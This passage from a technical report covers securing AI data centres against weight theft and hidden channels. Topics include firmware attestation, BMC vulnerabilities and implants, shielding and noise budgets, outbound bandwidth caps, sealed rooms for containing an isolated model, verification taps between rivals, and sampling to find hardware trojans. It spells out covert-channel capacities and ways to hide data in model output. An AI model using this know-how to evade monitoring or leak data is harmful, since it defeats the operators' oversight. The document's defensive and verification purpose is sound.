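| Management controller (BMC) | Controls power, start-up settings and updates | Yes, through its own port |
| Host processor | Starts the hardware and loads the operating system | Yes, during start-up, if network booting is on |
| Network card | Sends and receives packets | Yes, directly |
| Accelerator | Schedules work and protects memory | Only through another device, such as a network card |
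| Drive | Chooses where to store data | No, but it handles everything the host saves |
| Power supply | Regulates voltage and reports faults | Usually only through the power shelf's controller, which may have a management port |

Some network cards are almost servers themselves. Two of the six in each tray are NVIDIA's BlueField-3, which has 16 processor cores and normally runs its own copy of Linux. An examiner who checks only the host's operating system would miss the card's operating system, which has a direct connection to the network cable. Drives are less worrying if the host encrypts the weights before saving them, because the drive's firmware then never handles a readable copy.

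The BMCs need the most attention. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that an attack on the management systems can spread across a whole cluster. It recommends vetting firmware suppliers, but notes that buyers have little leverage because so few companies make AI hardware.

### From signed update to signed report

Suppose a vendor releases new firmware for a network card. A well-designed card allows five checks:

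1. **Signed update.** The vendor computes a hash of the file and signs it with a private key. The card holds the matching public key and rejects any file whose signature is wrong. It should also reject genuine files older than its current version, since they may contain flaws that the vendor has fixed.
2. **Secure boot.** Whenever the card starts, permanent code inside its chip checks the signature on the first piece of firmware before running it. That piece checks the next one, and so on.
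3. **Measurement.** Before each piece runs, the previous one computes its hash and adds it to a protected register.
4. **Attestation.** The examiner's computer sends the card a fresh random number. The card signs this number and the register's value with a secret key, and a certificate from the maker shows that the key belongs to a genuine card. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
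5. **Comparison.** The examiner compares the reported value with the reference values that the vendor has published.

Recording a new piece of code changes the register's value from *R* to *H*(*R*, *H*(code)), where *H* is the hash function. No command can set the register to a chosen value, so malicious firmware can't erase its own hash, which an earlier piece of code recorded before running it. The final value depends on every piece and the order in which they ran.

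A valid signature proves only that someone with the vendor's key signed the code, not that the code is harmless. A vendor that hides a function in its own firmware will sign that firmware too. Anyone who steals the key can also sign firmware. In 2023, criminals published data from the computer maker MSI that included keys for signing firmware. MSI had permanently tied some of its machines to those keys, so it couldn't replace the keys in machines it had already sold.

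Secure boot and measurement cover only the code that loads at start-up. If an intruder later exploits a flaw in the running firmware, the register still holds the measurement taken at start-up. A restart usually removes code that exists only in memory, but the intruder may be able to exploit the same flaw again.

A compromised root of trust can sign the expected value regardless of what the device is running, and physical access can be enough to compromise one. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from recent Intel server processors. Someone with such a key can sign false reports. This matters most to an inspector in a rival's data centre, because the owner can spend as much time alone with the servers as it likes.

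Comparing firmware with public reference values is most useful for detecting firmware altered for a single customer. The altered version won't match the public list unless the vendor adds its hash, which other customers could notice. But an owner that designs its own accelerators also controls the signing keys and the reference values. An inspector can then use attestation to confirm that all the accelerators run the same code, but still needs an independent way to review that code.

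### Flaws and an implant in management controllers

In December 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported finding an implant in iLO, the management firmware in HPE's servers. The implant repeatedly wiped the servers' disks. It also blocked firmware updates while making them appear to succeed, so an administrator checking the version number afterwards would have seen the new one. One giveaway was that the login page still had the old version's design. The affected servers were from a generation without a hardware root of trust, which might have stopped the altered firmware from starting.

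The implant had the access that a hidden communication function would need, although it was built for sabotage and there is no sign that it stole data. It also showed that a controller's self-reported version number is poor evidence of what the controller is running.

Rented and second-hand servers carry a related risk. In 2019, the security company Eclypsium showed that malicious BMC firmware could stay on a rented cloud server after one customer left and affect the next customer.

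On 11 March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, the management firmware that AMI sells to many server makers. The flaw lets an attacker take control of a BMC remotely without a password. AMI gave it the maximum severity score of 10.0, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*. On 25 June, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), added it to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used.

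It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. Eclypsium warns that attackers could use it to alter firmware, permanently damage hardware or make servers restart endlessly. The company sells protection against such attacks, but CISA's listing is independent evidence that the danger is real. The listing doesn't identify the victims, so it is unclear whether they included any AI companies.

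In January 2025, Supermicro issued fixes for three flaws in how its servers' BMCs checked the signatures on new firmware. One of the flaws could have let an attacker install a malicious update. Ivanov (2025), of the security company Binarly, reported in September that the company had found a way around the fix for that flaw (CVE-2025-7937). It had also found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products (CVE-2025-6198) that could defeat the BMC's root of trust.

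Supermicro's next fix, for CVE-2025-6198, was also incomplete. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* describes the remaining flaw, which could give an attacker lasting control of the BMC and access to the host. In January 2026, Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* listed more than 100 board models with one of two signature-checking flaws that Binarly had reported. Supermicro knew of no malicious use of the flaws, and an attacker would first need administrator access to the BMC or have to trick an administrator into installing a malicious firmware file.

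In August 2026, researchers from the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen further flaws in BMCs from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others. They also found 86,000 BMCs that anyone could reach from the internet, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*.

No one has shown that a maker planted any of these flaws. An intruder could still use them to install a hidden communication function on clean hardware, so a site that passed inspection on delivery may not stay clean. Keeping the BMCs on a network with no outside connection removes the easiest way to attack them, but an insider or a compromised host still could.

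### Reading the chip and rebuilding the code

Examiners can read a device's memory directly instead of relying on the device's own reports. Much of a server's firmware sits in flash memory chips on the circuit boards. With the server switched off, an examiner can attach a reader to a chip, copy its contents and compute their hash without running any of the server's code. At 20 megabits per second, copying a 64-megabyte chip takes about 26 seconds, though opening the server and reaching the chip takes much longer.

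The copy won't match the vendor's file exactly, because the same chip may also store settings, serial numbers and logs. The examiner has to compare only the code. The chip may also hold a backup version of the firmware, which the examiner needs to check.

Direct reading doesn't work for every device. Many controllers keep their firmware in memory inside the processor, and the maker has often locked that memory against reading. If the vendor encrypts the firmware, an examiner can confirm that nobody has changed it but can't study what it does. Even an unencrypted copy contains only machine instructions, without the names and comments programmers use to explain their code.

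Source code is much easier to review than compiled firmware, but the reviewer has to know that the firmware on the device came from that source. A reproducible build can establish this. The vendor publishes the source code, tools and settings, and anyone who compiles the firmware with them gets an identical file. Several independent groups can then compare their results with the vendor's file, excluding its signature.

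The backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many versions of Linux, shows why the comparison is worthwhile. An attacker spent years gaining the trust of the project's maintainer. An engineer discovered the backdoor in March 2024. A crucial piece of it was in the packaged releases but not in the public code repository, so people who reviewed only the repository would not have seen that piece.

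### Open firmware

OpenBMC is an open-source firmware project for management controllers, and NVIDIA is among the companies that build on it. An owner with the source code can remove services it doesn't need, including ones that communicate. However, the owner can install the modified firmware only if the hardware accepts firmware signed by the owner, and many servers don't. Vendors may also add their own closed components, so a product based on OpenBMC may not be entirely open source.

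Open firmware can also contain serious mistakes. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) reports that in September 2026 runZero disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC that could let an attacker bypass the login check or gain extra privileges.

A flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server start-up firmware, went unnoticed for much longer. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes how the company found it with an internal research model and helped fix it. Google's AI review system had flagged the same flaw in May, according to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026). Google's engineers then used it to start an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot, the check meant to prevent this, still on. Anthropic's model found the flaw in early September using only the source code.

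An attacker could exploit the flaw only by reaching a machine over the network while it was booting from that network. As of 2 December, nobody had reported an attack. The corrected source code is available, but Anthropic warns that the fix could take months to reach the machines in use. Until then, an isolated laboratory with a few servers can turn off network booting and start them from their own drives. A large cluster may depend on network booting, so its owner would have to restrict access to the network it boots from instead.

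Anyone could have read the faulty code for 18 years, so publishing source code does not guarantee that someone will find a flaw in it. But two AI systems found this one independently within about four months, which suggests that open firmware is becoming more valuable. The same tools should help detect deliberate backdoors, since a careful attacker could disguise one as an ordinary programming error.

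### Outside audits and Caliptra

A buyer who can't get the source code may be able to rely on a reviewer who has seen it. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared designs for data-centre hardware, launched an audit programme called S.A.F.E. in 2023. Approved outside companies review a device's firmware and hardware and publish a short report. The report includes the hash of the firmware they reviewed, so buyers can check that their devices run the same version.

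S.A.F.E. confirms that a competent review took place but doesn't set a standard that devices must meet, as Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* explains. In January 2026, the Open Compute Project added S.O.L.I.D., which sets security requirements for each kind of device. Production firmware must carry signatures designed to resist future quantum computers, devices must block a return to older firmware versions, and a root of trust must measure the firmware for attestation.

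S.O.L.I.D. also has requirements for the root of trust itself, such as protection against attacks that deliberately cause errors in the chip. According to Semiconductor Engineering, these apply to servers, accelerators and network switches, but not to network cards or drives. That is a weakness for preventing hidden communication, because a network card has the most direct route for sending data out. A device is also allowed to miss a requirement if the reviewer documents why it is secure anyway, so buyers need to read the report and not just look for the S.O.L.I.D. name.

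The article predicts that S.O.L.I.D. and S.A.F.E. could become the default for business buyers, but it promotes a review service sold by the test-equipment company Keysight. For now, a large buyer can make the reports a condition of purchase.

S.O.L.I.D.'s preferred root of trust is Caliptra, an open design that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA began developing together in 2022. Chip companies can build it into their processors, accelerators and other chips. Its circuit design and firmware are public, so anyone can look for flaws in them.

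Caliptra's design is public, but a particular chip could contain an altered copy, so examiners would still have to compare the finished circuit with the design. Caliptra takes up only a small part of a chip, so mathematical proofs and microscope imaging are more realistic for it than for a whole accelerator. Even a perfect Caliptra block would only identify the firmware that the accelerator loaded, and somebody would still have to review that firmware.

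### What outsiders can check in an accelerator

Outsiders can identify much of an accelerator's firmware but can read very little of its source code. In 2022, NVIDIA published the source code of its Linux kernel driver, which runs on the host processor. The firmware inside the GPU comes as signed files without source code. Researchers can study the unencrypted parts as machine instructions, but they can't install a modified version because the GPU would reject it.

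NVIDIA publishes reference values and the source code of a program that checks its GPUs' attestation reports. A customer can therefore confirm that a GPU is running an approved firmware version without knowing everything that version does. No leading data-centre accelerator appears to have its complete firmware source public.

Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft calls for owners to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. Owners must verify that the host can't read the accelerator's protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware. The accelerator must reject unsigned firmware even when an attacker fully controls the host. Firmware implements the other protections, so anyone who can change it could switch off memory isolation, attestation and encryption.

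As with network isolation, the tests need positive controls, so the testers should try installing a genuine update as well as an unsigned one. To test attestation, they could load two approved firmware versions in turn and confirm that the reported measurements match the right reference values each time. These tests can reveal a missing or badly configured protection, but properly signed firmware with a hidden function would pass all of them.

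The draft also names gaps in current products. In NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected area of the host processor. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator itself to control both, so that a compromised host can't interfere. For the newer Vera Rubin, NVIDIA advertises protection across the whole rack, including the host processors, which suggests that customers still have to trust those processors. Thiergart and colleagues add that commercial accelerator makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. SL5 has to cover physical attacks because its assumed adversary may have people inside the building.

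An attacker who controls the host might also combine several harmless-looking operations into a sequence that leaks data, even though the accelerator has checked the signature on each one. Current products have no mechanism to prevent this. The accelerator's firmware could allow operations only in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that also removes the need to trust the host processor. Alternatively, the owner could merge many operations into one larger program and verify it in advance. This doesn't require the chip company's help, but it may make the software more complicated.

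Owners can't add most of the missing protections after delivery. Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop and urge AI companies to negotiate with chip companies while the design can still change. They want SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, but they list whether suitable accelerators will be available by then as an open question.

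## Limiting and monitoring what can leave the building

An owner who has searched the servers and checked the firmware may still have missed a hidden function. Instead of trying to prove every chip clean, the owner can assume that some of the hardware is compromised and restrict what it could send. This means checking walls, pipes and a limited number of cables, which people can see and measure, rather than billions of transistors. These barriers also limit leaks from clean hardware, but they never reduce a leak to zero, so they protect some secrets much better than others.

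### How noise limits a signal

The maximum rate of a hidden transmission depends on its bandwidth, which is the range of frequencies it can use, and on how strong the signal is compared with the background noise at the receiver. The Shannon–Hartley theorem, a basic result of information theory, combines them:

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

*C* is the maximum rate in bits per second, *B* is the bandwidth in hertz, and *S*/*N* is the signal power divided by the noise power. No encoding method can exceed this rate, so a defender who knows *B* and *S*/*N* can calculate the limit without guessing how skilled the attacker is.

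Engineers usually express the ratio in decibels, where every 10 decibels is a factor of ten. A signal at +20 decibels is 100 times as strong as the noise, and one at −20 decibels is a hundredth as strong.

| Signal relative to noise | Maximum rate in a 1-gigahertz band | Maximum rate in a 10-kilohertz band |
|---|---|---|
| +60 decibels | 20 gigabits/s | 200 kilobits/s |
| +20 decibels | 6.7 gigabits/s | 67 kilobits/s |
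| 0 decibels | 1 gigabit/s | 10 kilobits/s |
| −20 decibels | 14 megabits/s | 140 bits/s |
| −40 decibels | 140 kilobits/s | 1.4 bits/s |
| −62 decibels | 0.9 kilobits/s | 1 bit every 2 minutes |

Weakening a strong signal reduces its maximum data rate much less than its power. Lowering it from 60 to 0 decibels relative to the noise cuts its power a millionfold but that rate only twentyfold. Once the signal is well below the noise, each tenfold cut in power cuts the rate about tenfold, so the last layers of shielding reduce the rate by the largest factor.

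In May 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in California, published a worked example of limiting a 1-gigahertz band to 1 kilobit per second in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*. The ratio of capacity to bandwidth, *C*/*B*, must be one millionth, so the signal-to-noise ratio, *S*/*N*, must be 2^0.000001 − 1, or about 0.0000007. This means the noise must be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal, a difference of roughly 62 decibels.

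The author adds that some existing enclosures already weaken radio signals by 100 decibels. This figure can't be compared directly with the 62 decibels, because it compares the signal inside the wall with the signal outside, while the 62 compares the signal with the noise. If a 1-milliwatt transmitter sat behind such a wall and an ideal receiver just outside picked up everything that got through, the signal would be only about 16 decibels below the unavoidable electrical noise at room temperature. The theoretical limit on the data rate would then be about 36 megabits per second.

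A real attacker would be unlikely to get near that figure, but it explains why defenders also keep receivers at a distance and add noise. Ten metres of guarded space would weaken a 1-gigahertz signal by roughly another 50 decibels, assuming simple antennas, lowering the limit to a few hundred bits per second. A larger antenna would recover some of the loss.

### Shielding, filters and breaks

Each physical path out of a room needs its own barrier. The MIRI survey lists experiments in which researchers sent data along such paths at rates from 5 bits per second to 17 megabits per second. The table gives the survey's main countermeasures.

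| Measure | What it is for | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Metal enclosure around a room or racks | Radio and light | Doors, seams and openings; very slow magnetic signals |
| Air ducts with right-angled bends | Radio and sound through the vents | The racks still need a strong airflow |
| Filters on power cables | Signals on the electricity supply | The filter has to let the supply itself through |
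| Air gaps and vibration mounts | Sound through metal and concrete | Pipes and cables still bridge the gap |
| Coolant falling through air in a clear tank | Sound, electrical signals and hidden cables in the pipes | More plumbing to maintain |
| Converting light to electricity and back | Signals hidden in the light itself | Messages hidden in the data pass through |
| Added noise, with sensors listening | Whatever gets past the other barriers | The attacker must not be able to predict the noise |

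In theory, a millimetre of steel would weaken an 800-megahertz radio signal by more than 1,200 decibels. Real enclosures weaken signals far less, almost always because of the openings needed for people, air and cables.

Power cables are harder to secure because specialist filters, though good at blocking high frequencies, typically let through signals of up to several kilohertz. With 10 kilohertz of bandwidth and a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, one cable could carry 67 kilobits per second. The author counts 64 such cables in a group of eight racks, which together could carry 4.3 megabits per second, more than 800 times the 5 kilobits per second the design would tolerate. The author proposes adding noise to the cables as well, and expects this to cut each cable's capacity to tens of bits per second.

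Without a workaround, the added noise would also drown out the inspectors' own sensors. Inspectors can give the sensor a copy of the noise pattern to subtract, and ordinary radios have removed 39 decibels of noise this way. Alternatively, they can pause the noise at moments the attacker can't predict and take sensor readings during the pauses.

The SL5 draft starts from the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues place every system that can reach protected data in a "red zone", where the walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. They ban windows unless a safety code requires one. The zone must meet TEMPEST requirements, with radio shielding and dedicated power conditioning so that nobody can read the machines' activity from the power line. All equipment must be wired, with any wireless parts removed or disabled. Servers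 that process the protected models must also be in racks built to NSA 94-106, a US specification for radio-shielded enclosures.

Cables that carry these servers' traffic out of the red zone must run through hardened, alarmed conduit even if the traffic is encrypted. The government's ordinary rules require this only for unencrypted traffic.

Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how strong the rack shielding must be, or whether a reduced version of the NSA specification would be enough. They also leave open how to isolate power and cooling shared by several zones, and whether a company's own certification of its rooms gives much assurance. The rack shielding may be the hardest part to build. MIRI's author points out that a shielded AI rack still needs strong airflow, heavy power cables and many optical fibres, and prefers a cheaper enclosure backed by noise and sensors.

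### Capping the declared connections

A sealed room does little to keep data in if it has a fast network cable. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require a hardware limit on how fast data can leave a "weight enclave", the innermost network that holds the protected models. A link built from slow parts stays slow even if an intruder gains control of the software, which would defeat a software limit. The hardware limit also slows thefts that nobody notices.

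The company has to choose the limit itself. If it wants a one-terabyte model to take at least a year to leak, it can allow about 250 kilobits per second. At four bytes for each token (the word fragments that language models produce), that is enough for about 8,000 tokens per second. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to work within such a low limit. The company can move programs that need a lot of data into the enclave, or remove a model's intermediate reasoning before sending out its answer. It can also send out only the plan for an experiment and have weaker models outside run it.

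A limit like this suits internal research much better than a commercial service. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, or 400 million in total. Sending those tokens out takes about 13 gigabits per second, and a connection that fast could also carry out a one-terabyte model in about ten minutes. A company serving customers on this scale can't limit its outgoing bandwidth enough to prevent this, so it has to monitor what leaves.

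One-way links, often called data diodes, let data travel in only one direction. A typical one is a glass fibre with a laser at one end and only a light detector at the other. A laboratory can use it to load software into an isolated site without opening a path out. The sender gets no confirmation that the data arrived, so it has to include extra data that lets the receiver repair errors. An inward link could still deliver a command to a hidden function.

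### MIRI's design for existing data centres

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* combines many of these measures into a system that inspectors could add to a rival's data centre. A sheet-metal enclosure surrounds each group of eight NVIDIA racks, with more metal between the racks. Inside, a noise source points at the racks and an antenna monitors for signals that shouldn't be there. The inspectors' own equipment converts outgoing light to electricity and back. A plate of tempered glass under each rack shatters if someone drills up from a tunnel. Guards, cameras and unannounced inspections protect the barriers.

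The design tolerates a few kilobits per second, and the author estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% as much as the racks. But nobody has built it, and it is based on a three-week survey of published research. The author expects governments to want a prototype and a team to try to defeat it before they rely on it.

The author is also unsure whether dismantling sample machines would favour the inspectors or an owner who has hidden something well, and found the cost of mass-produced power filters hard to estimate. The claim that the survey covers every physical path most needs testing, and the author calls it a strong claim and asks readers to challenge it. Shannon–Hartley gives a firm limit for each path on the list, but it can't be used to find paths that the list omits.

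Leaks from separate groups of racks add up. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs would contain about 350 groups of eight racks. If each group leaked 5 kilobits per second and nothing blocked the signals at the outer wall, the total would be about 1.7 megabits per second.

A company could use the same enclosures and filters to defend itself against foreign spies, but they would lose some of their deterrent effect. The deterrence relies on an owner who has too much to lose from being caught, and the paper suggests keeping the sensors' true sensitivity secret so that the owner has to assume the worst. A spy agency that has already copied the weights may not care much about being discovered.

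### Stopping a theft or stopping a message

If stealing a large model's weights takes a year, the company has time to notice the theft, and the model may be outdated by the time the last piece arrives. The company's main task is therefore to find the paths that could carry data out quickly and slow them down.

To ensure that no message leaves an isolated model, a laboratory has to remove every path out of the room, which is realistic for a small experiment but not for a cluster that draws megawatts. An eight-GPU server draws about 14 kilowatts, so a household battery stores about enough energy for a one-hour experiment. A cubic metre of water inside the room could absorb the heat while warming by about 12 degrees. With the door shut, the experiment could run without a network cable, power line or coolant pipe crossing the wall.

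The sealed room would also block incoming messages, which an outbound cap doesn't do. The researchers still have to learn the result, but if they take out only a yes-or-no answer from each run, that answer can reveal at most one bit. Twenty runs could still convey one of about a million messages, so the number of runs matters too. The laboratory must also keep or destroy the drives afterwards, because data can leave later on a drive that someone reuses elsewhere.

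### Network taps between rivals

For cases where the owner and the inspector are rivals, Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that would sit on every data cable between the cluster and the outside world.

Before a packet of data leaves, the gateway overwrites the parts of its header that a sender can normally choose freely, because these could hold a message. The replacement values come from random numbers that neither side controls, because each side commits to a number before seeing the other's and the gateway combines the two. The gateway then releases packets on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the information that their timing could carry.

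A tap sends the inspector only hashes of the data, and the owner stores the original data. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the owner a copy of everything the tap sends. Later, the inspector can pick any hash and demand that the matching data go to a secure facility, where computers the inspector trusts rerun the calculation and check whether it was allowed.

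The largest remaining leak is the text the models produce. AI calculations can vary slightly from run to run, so the checkers have to accept small differences. The owner could use that tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits per token, or 40 megabits per second across the cluster. This is 8,000 times the 5 kilobits per second that MIRI's design would allow through the walls, so expensive shielding would achieve little until someone closes this leak. Cankaya and colleagues think making the calculations exactly repeatable can close it, and they point to software that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026 for this purpose. They estimate that faked equipment failures could carry only about a kilobit a day.

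The gateway exists only as a design, though engineers already use many of its components. Cankaya and colleagues say it still needs testing. The gateway does not limit hidden messages coming into the data centre.

### Why arms control never settled the question

The owner might suspect that the tap is a spying device, and the inspector might suspect that the owner has tampered with it. Nuclear arms control has faced the same problem since the early 1990s. Before a state dismantles a warhead, inspectors may want proof that it is real. Measuring its radiation would provide that, but would also reveal how the weapon is built. Researchers therefore proposed an information barrier, a machine that measures the radiation and shows only "pass" or "fail".

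The owner must be certain that this machine leaks nothing, and the inspector that it isn't rigged. Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) explains that an owner who builds the machine and controls the room can make it show a green light every time. Kütt and Glaser (2019) concluded in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that no design had won wide acceptance after almost thirty years of research.

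Each side's checks undermine the other's. The inspector may need to take the machine apart after the measurement, but by then it has handled secret data and the owner won't want to release it. The owner needs time with the machine beforehand, and could use that time to alter it. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could examine it for eight hours, partly dismantling it in the inspectors' presence, and stored it between uses. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes these rules and calls authentication an open problem.

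New START could work without a solution because its inspections needed only simple instruments. Inspectors used neutron counters mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear, and they tested the counters largely by checking that they responded to a known radiation source. Earlier agreements had focused on missiles and bombers rather than warheads. New START expired in February 2026, so no treaty in force between the United States and Russia now creates pressure to go further.

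The prototypes also became too complicated to trust. One used five computers, and another ran Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser instead built a simpler machine around an Apple IIe home computer. Its 6502 processor, designed in the 1970s, has 4,237 transistors, and researchers have mapped them all. A Rubin GPU has about 80 million times as many. The processor's age also helps, because its designers could hardly have planned a backdoor for a use that nobody had thought of. The machine could detect small differences in radiation in two to three minutes.

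In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) use a circuit with no digital chips. It has about 500 simple parts that people can X-ray or take apart, and only 15 carry the raw signal from the detector. They argue that nobody can currently confirm that a digital chip with millions of transistors, made at around 50 nanometres, contains no undeclared logic.

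That claim may be slightly too strong, since the Bochum researchers found every added cell on chips made at sizes down to 28 nanometres. But their method destroys the chip, so neither side could use it on the machine that takes the measurement. Kowitt and colleagues concede that someone could swap one of their simple parts during manufacture or shipping. They don't define a procedure for certifying the circuit, and their checks don't cover the detector, its power supply or the cables.

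Simple electronics are also far too slow for a data centre. The Apple IIe takes about 50 microseconds to record one pulse of radiation. In that time, a single 100-gigabit cable carries five million bits.

### Who checks the tap

*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes an earlier arms-control design that splits the machine between the two sides, so they don't have to trust the same processor. The owner supplies the hardware that handles the secret data, and the inspector supplies the firmware for that hardware. Each side also provides its own unit for receiving the result.

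Cankaya and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI. Each side brings its own processors and watches the other's output. If the inspector's tap sends anything except the correct hashes, the owner's copy will reveal it. If the owner's equipment alters the outgoing hashes, the inspector can detect the change in the same way. Both sides need to trust only the passive parts, such as the splitters, which contain no logic and are much easier to examine than a chip.

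A tap supplied by the inspector could contain a hidden radio, so the owner has to search and shield it just as the inspector shields the racks. Both sides also need guards or cameras they trust, because someone could replace a splitter overnight.

Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple, public design for the monitoring devices. The two sides could then oversee manufacturing, scan the finished devices and dismantle a random sample. This is much more practical for a small tap than for an accelerator, but both sides must still agree on what counts as a clean chip. Vavrek and colleagues offer an additional test. The inspector feeds a device a secret series of random settings before handing it over, repeats the series when the device comes back, and compares the results. In a demonstration with a radiation detector, this test caught two kinds of tampering, but it can't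 reveal a function that was there before the first run.

### Trusted chips instead of taps

Some proposals would extend attestation from firmware to computations, so that the accelerator signs a record of each one for the inspector to check. Baker and colleagues consider this potentially the most precise method, because the chip has direct access to the code and data, while a tap captures only what crosses a cable.

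The inspector would have to trust a chip that the rival may have designed, manufactured or had years to attack. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't repair flaws in the circuits after production, and replacing 4 million insecure GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Taps avoid replacing the accelerators, but a tap at the edge of a data centre misses everything that happens inside. To see all the traffic between accelerators, engineers would have to modify connections that are proprietary or inside the chip's package. If the traffic is encrypted, someone has to share the keys with the system that analyses it. Baker and colleagues also propose power meters and other sensors, which could reveal that a cluster is doing more work than its owner has declared. These would help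 against an owner who runs a forbidden calculation inside and sends out only a short result. But measurements from outside are imprecise, and a small amount of hidden work could fall within the margin of error.

For clusters already in service, taps and sensors seem more promising. Inspectors can add them without waiting for a new generation of chips, and can replace a faulty monitor without replacing the accelerator. Signed reports from the chips would still be useful additional evidence.

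If the evidence remains unclear, the two sides can switch the hardware off as a last resort. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect monitoring to prevent violations at known sites largely because this option exists. It is much easier to confirm that a building draws no power than what its chips are calculating, but an owner would agree to a shutdown only in extreme circumstances.

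### Sites that nobody has declared

A tap can't help at a data centre the inspector doesn't know about. A state could allow every kind of monitoring at its declared sites and do the forbidden work elsewhere. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem out of their design.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden sites is the part of an agreement most likely to fail as the computing needed for a violation shrinks. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, employ fewer people and leave fewer records. The research group Epoch AI has located data centres housing about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It looked only for large sites, and a government could find more, but hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

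Tracking chips from the factory would be easier, because few companies can make them. It would stop new chips from disappearing but wouldn't find the ones already sold. Baker and colleagues add whistleblowers, staff interviews and espionage, which might expose both hidden sites and hidden devices at declared sites.

Inspectors can also visit in person. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable today, with decades of precedent from nuclear safeguards. But visits take a lot of labour and can't be continuous. The most demanding level of AI audit, which combines short-notice visits with destructive tests of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible, so inspectors must choose which sites to visit and which machines to open.

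## How many devices to inspect, and what it costs

Some inspections destroy a chip or take a server out of use for days, so examiners check a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. The sample size they need depends mainly on how many devices an attacker has altered.

### The chance of catching one

Suppose an attacker has altered a share *p* of the devices, and examiners pick devices at random. Each pick has a 1 − *p* chance of being clean, so the chance that all *n* picks are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one altered device is therefore

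1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of the devices are altered, examiners need a random sample of 299 for a 95% chance of including at least one altered device, because the chance of picking only unaltered ones is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 0.05. As a rule of thumb, the sample size for a 95% chance is three divided by the altered share.

Examiners also miss some alterations. The International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), a standard for inspecting plants in international trade, accounts for such misses by multiplying *p* by the chance that inspecting a bad item reveals the problem. The blue team in Bochum found 37 of 40 planted changes, or 92.5%. If examiners recognised altered devices at that rate, they would need to inspect 323 devices instead of 299. Forty changes are too few to measure the rate precisely, and a true rate of 80% would raise the number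 to 373.

The table gives the number of inspections needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one altered device. The "exact" column accounts for the shrinking number of uninspected devices as examiners work through a fleet of 10,000.

| Altered share | Altered devices in 10,000 | Simple formula | Exact, for a fleet of 10,000 | Simple formula, 92.5% recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 29 | 29 | 31 |
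| 1% | 100 | 299 | 294 | 323 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2,995 | 2,588 | 3,238 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 29,956 | 9,500 | Impossible |

Inspecting more devices compensates only for random misses. If a trojan consists of cells that look identical to the correct ones, examiners would not find it even if they photographed every chip in the fleet.

The 95% means that a fleet with 1% of its devices altered would still pass the inspection one time in 20, not that a fleet that has passed is 95% likely to be clean.

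### One targeted machine

Sampling works badly against an attacker who alters a single device. If one device in 10,000 is altered, inspecting *n* of them gives an *n*/10,000 chance of finding it, so a 95% chance takes 9,500 inspections. If each inspection destroys the device, the buyer keeps only 500, and the chance, calculated before any inspections, that the altered device will be among them is 5%. If examiners recognise only 92.5% of altered devices, even inspecting all 10,000 wouldn't give a 95% chance of finding it.

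Even if five chips in a batch of 10,000 were altered, testers would have to destroy 58% of the batch to have a 99% chance of catching at least one, according to *TPAD* (2015), a paper on chips that check themselves for trojans. The exact formula gives about 60%. Destroying a few chips works well only if all or most of the chips in a batch contain the trojan. A foundry could alter only part of a batch by paying for a second set of masks, as *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out.

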